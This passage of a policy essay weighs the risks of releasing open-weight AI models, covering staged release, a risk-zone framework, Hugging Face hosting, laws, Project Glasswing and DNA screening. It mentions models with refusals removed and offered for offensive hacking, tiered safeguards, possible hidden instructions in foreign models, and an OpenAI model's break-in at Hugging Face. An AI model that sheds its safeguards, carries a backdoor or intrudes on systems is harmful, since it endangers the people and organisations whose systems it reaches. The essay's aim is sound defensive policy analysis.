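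In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the comparison is a "moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversees it. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If every developer accepts releases that add up to 5% to the existing risk, 15 releases can double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this, but once one developer has ignored it, the others lose business by obeying it without making anyone safer.

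The result also depends on which models count as already available. If a hosted model can write an exploit but its filters block the request, a criminal can't really use that ability. An open-weight model with the same skill then adds a lot of risk, even though AI could already write the exploit.

Staged release means giving access to a few trusted users before everyone else. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which went to selected security partners two weeks before the weights became public. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. That restriction can work on Z.ai's own servers, but Axios reports that the company acknowledged it can't control how people use or modify the published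 weights.

Two weeks is very little time to fix flaws before a model's weights are released. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview take two weeks to repair on average. If one of Z.ai's partners had reported a flaw on the first day, the repair would have been ready at about the time the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it. A longer delay would help more, but a competitor may publish something similar first if the developer waits several months.

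Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for such decisions in November 2026. It has four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, flaws in the model and human error.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-equipped team could get out of it by retraining it.
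- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release is too dangerous when the environment, the threats and the capability together outweigh society's resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, after hospitals and power companies have improved their security. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, partly because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for others to use.

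The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model freely, but a model is green only if the risk stays acceptable even for altered copies. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. If a developer publishes a model and later decides it is red, only measures by other people can help.

The framework's main weakness is that developers judge their own models. It has no formula for combining the four dimensions, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They offer GLM-5.3, Z.ai's own product, as an example of good practice. They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted models, and recommend simplified tests for models well below that level. A developer could therefore justify light testing of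 a model that is behind the best hosted models but ahead of everything else a criminal can download.

### Websites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can refuse to distribute the most dangerous copies. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 made for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that its uploader was still offering an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Another uploader offered a version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

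The policy depends on what a model is designed for, so an uploader may be able to keep almost the same files online by describing them differently. A rule based on what a model does in tests would be harder to evade, but it would also remove models that security staff and researchers use. Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Woodward, the security expert who criticised the mass distribution of these models, agrees that they help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that this outweighs the danger.

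A website could keep the strongest stripped models available to researchers and check who asks for them. One uploader already makes people accept conditions before downloading, but anybody can click "accept". Real identity checks would stop mainly casual misuse, because some users would go to other sites instead. Hugging Face may also have little reason to be strict. Stokel-Walker mentions Nvidia's purchase of the company, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia also organised an open letter defending such models in July 2026.

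Cloud companies have some power over these operators too, because many can't afford a machine for the largest models and have to rent one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. A rule like this would miss most of these operators, because they may not be foreign and they run models that somebody else has trained. Renting a machine for a week to run a compressed GLM-5.3 also looks like any other small order.

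A company can also know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's work, and hospitals and banks pay it not to do that. When researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, none of the companies that ran the model for them intervened.

Identity checks could still help police find an attacker afterwards, and so deter some people. In the earlier example of an attacker who stood to gain 10, raising the chance of retaliation from 5% to 15% would raise the expected loss from 5 to 15, and a rational attacker would hold back. But someone with a powerful enough desktop computer would avoid the checks entirely.

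### Laws and whom they reach

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither law bans publishing model weights.

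The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. According to Tse and colleagues, developers who follow the Act's code of practice report serious incidents, protect these models from theft and test them, including against deliberate attacks. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the Act.

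| Law | Open-weight models | Foreign developers | Private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered above 10²⁶ calculations | Covered in principle, but hard to punish without an American business | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties if the model poses systemic risk | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | No duties for purely personal use |

These thresholds may miss the models that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation set by the American threshold and little more than half of that set by the European one. Newer models may have taken more, but training keeps getting more efficient, so a threshold based on computation covers less each year. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was also far below $500 million, though a company like Alibaba takes in much more.

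The EU has some power over foreign companies that do business in Europe because it can fine them. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but for an open-weight model that would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

Someone who makes a large enough change to a model can become legally responsible for it as its provider. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the retraining should use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

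*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people in unintended ways, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. A sponsor of its original version said it was aimed at a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

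No American law now stops an American company from publishing dangerous weights. A power to block releases could, but it would have little effect on a company that publishes them from China. A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Like the export-control order of June 2026, this power would work on hosted models but not on private copies.

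The Chinese government has the most direct power over the developers of today's strongest open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, 2025) describes China's 2023 generative AI rules as covering open models but dealing mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Any limit on open releases would need China's agreement to work worldwide.

Governments could also make it a crime to modify a model for harmful purposes. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to outlaw possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. That ban is easy to justify because almost nobody has an innocent use for such a tool. A model that writes exploits does have innocent uses, so a wider law would have to depend on the person's intent, which is hard to prove. It would also do little to deter someone who is already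 planning mass murder. It would mainly affect people who sell or advertise models with their safeguards removed, because they have to be visible to customers.

### Repairing software before attackers get there

Project Glasswing gives defenders a strong hosted model before attackers can download an equal one. Anthropic started it in April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By late May they had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July.

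Finding flaws has been much easier than repairing them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest assessment so far. The company, which sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings. Of the 37,966 findings listed on 2 November, 217 (about 0.6%) had been repaired. In the previous eight weeks, the record had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier that almost nothing was getting repaired and that Anthropic withheld the details (Schneier, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing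 Update*).

The 0.6% figure makes the project look worse than it is. It leaves out flaws that partners found in their own software, such as the 271 that Mozilla found and fixed in one version of Firefox. The record also seems to miss some repairs, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the record lists as fixed. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But none of this explains why repairs have been so slow since September.

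VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the project worked, since attackers can't easily use flaws that are undisclosed or already fixed.

Even a well-funded maker like Mozilla has much work left to do. It had repaired those 271 flaws months before GLM-5.3 broke into every Firefox version in Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment. Faster updates would have helped more than finding another hundred flaws. Organisations can also protect themselves without relying on any single repair. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-step logins and detailed logs. The criminal behind the AI-assisted firewall break-ins gave up on networks with proper defences.

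Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its models. The Hacker News reports a test of one model on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the level meant for defensive work, and none at the level meant for authorised attacks on a client's systems. A company that hosts its model can therefore give different people very different amounts of help, provided it can tell who they are.

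### Slowing down a biological attack

A person who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, and it places the duty on companies that authorities can find and whose licences they can revoke.

Screening of DNA orders is far from complete. Many suppliers do it voluntarily, and a customer refused by one can try another. In an authorised test, researchers at MIT obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. Screening software can also miss known toxins that have been redesigned with AI, as a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in 2025. After its makers updated the software, it caught most of them. Compulsory screening would close the easiest route to dangerous DNA,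 but machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory will need similar controls.

Disease surveillance helps after a pathogen has been released. Laboratories look for unusual genetic material in sewage or patient samples so that health authorities notice an outbreak sooner. If infections double every three days, noticing nine days earlier lets authorities act when there are an eighth as many. The benefit depends on what they do next. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's sequence was published, so an early warning helps a country much more if it has protective equipment in store.

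These measures would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so they are easier to justify than measures that would help only against a rare attacker.

### Bostrom's remedies

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what a civilisation would need if it invented something that any of millions of people could use to destroy it. The civilisation could stop developing dangerous technology or try to change people's motives, but he doubts that either would be reliable enough. Preventive policing could catch people before they act, and effective global governance could make sure that every country does its share.

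Bostrom's most extreme version of preventive policing is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers review the recordings and can send help or police. He uses it to illustrate what an extreme case might require and doesn't recommend building it now. He also suggests a much milder policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

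The obvious objection is that this could enable tyranny, because a government that can see everyone preparing a weapon can also see everyone organising an opposition party. If it governs the whole world, nobody outside it can help the opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but thinks the alternative could be worse in a vulnerable enough world. That may be true, but a government would have to build the system before anyone could be sure the world was that vulnerable. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated catastrophic harm from centralised power almost as likely as harm from weapons and cyberattacks.

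Mass surveillance also works poorly against rare threats. Suppose a million people run downloaded models and one of them is planning a catastrophe. A detector that always flags the guilty and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one correct alarm. The police would have to investigate everyone flagged, probably by searching their private computers.

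Watching materials restricts freedom much less than watching people. Far fewer people buy synthetic DNA than own a computer, and checking an order doesn't require listening to conversations. But this works only where an attack needs something that few people buy. Hacking doesn't need any such purchase, so the people who run computers have to defend them.

### The case for openness

Saving money is only one argument for publishing weights. With the weights, outsiders can look for bias and security flaws in the model itself, and attack it with the same tools that criminals use. Studying how a model works inside often requires its weights, as did much of the research on tamper resistance.

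Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best example of openness helping defenders. When hosted models refused to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's model, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. 华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, reports that AI worked through more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen passwords in those records never left the company's computers. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide published on Hugging Face, advises other companies to set up a model on their own machines before they need it.

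A better system of verified access, such as the one Anthropic now offers, might have solved the company's problem with refusals. The company would still have had to send its records to somebody else, so its privacy problem would have remained. The same applies to hospitals with patient files and to governments that don't want a foreign company to read their documents or cut off their service.

Open weights also spread power. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let people outside a few countries and laboratories develop AI, adapt it to their own languages and influence how society governs it. If only three companies had capable models, those companies and their governments could decide who may use AI and for what, whereas someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need their permission to use it.

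Saxe also makes a national security argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He grants that criminals can make open-weight models more useful to themselves than hosted ones. But he worries more that most AI in democracies could run on models that Beijing indirectly controls, and that those models could execute commands on important servers. He wants American companies to publish stronger open models. Some members of Congress support a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

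Saxe doesn't estimate how likely it is that a Chinese model contains hidden instructions, so his claim that this risk "dramatically outweighs" the risk from criminals is a judgement. His point about numbers is also limited, because having more defenders doesn't help a hospital whose staff are too busy to install a patch.

### Where the two sides agree and where they don't

People on both sides want faster repairs, better security, and early access to strong AI for defenders. Few object to publishing models too weak to do serious harm. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights and didn't sign Nvidia's letter, says it doesn't want to ban open-weight models. Masnick replies that the company would ban everything that makes them good.

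One disagreement is about whether it is harder to undo a mistaken release or a mistaken restriction. Supporters of restriction stress that nobody can take back published weights. Supporters of openness answer that dependence on a few companies can be permanent too, because companies that control a technology everyone needs can use their power to keep others out.

The two sides also tend to have different dangers in mind. People who write about hacking often favour openness, because the same model that finds a flaw can help to repair it, and nobody can exploit the flaw once it is repaired. In biology, a model that helped someone design a germ might also help to design a vaccine, but people would fall ill in the months it took to test and distribute it. This is a reason to treat the two subjects differently. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and still publish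 a model that is good at programming, though defenders would still have to deal with the hacking risk.

A possible compromise is to give the weights only to approved researchers and companies. This preserves much of the scrutiny and research, and lets the holders keep their data private. But any holder could leak the weights, and one leak makes the model available to everyone. If each of ten holders has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With a hundred holders, it is about 63%. This approach can therefore work for a small group of auditors and vaccine laboratories, but it can't give millions of people the independence that supporters of openness want.
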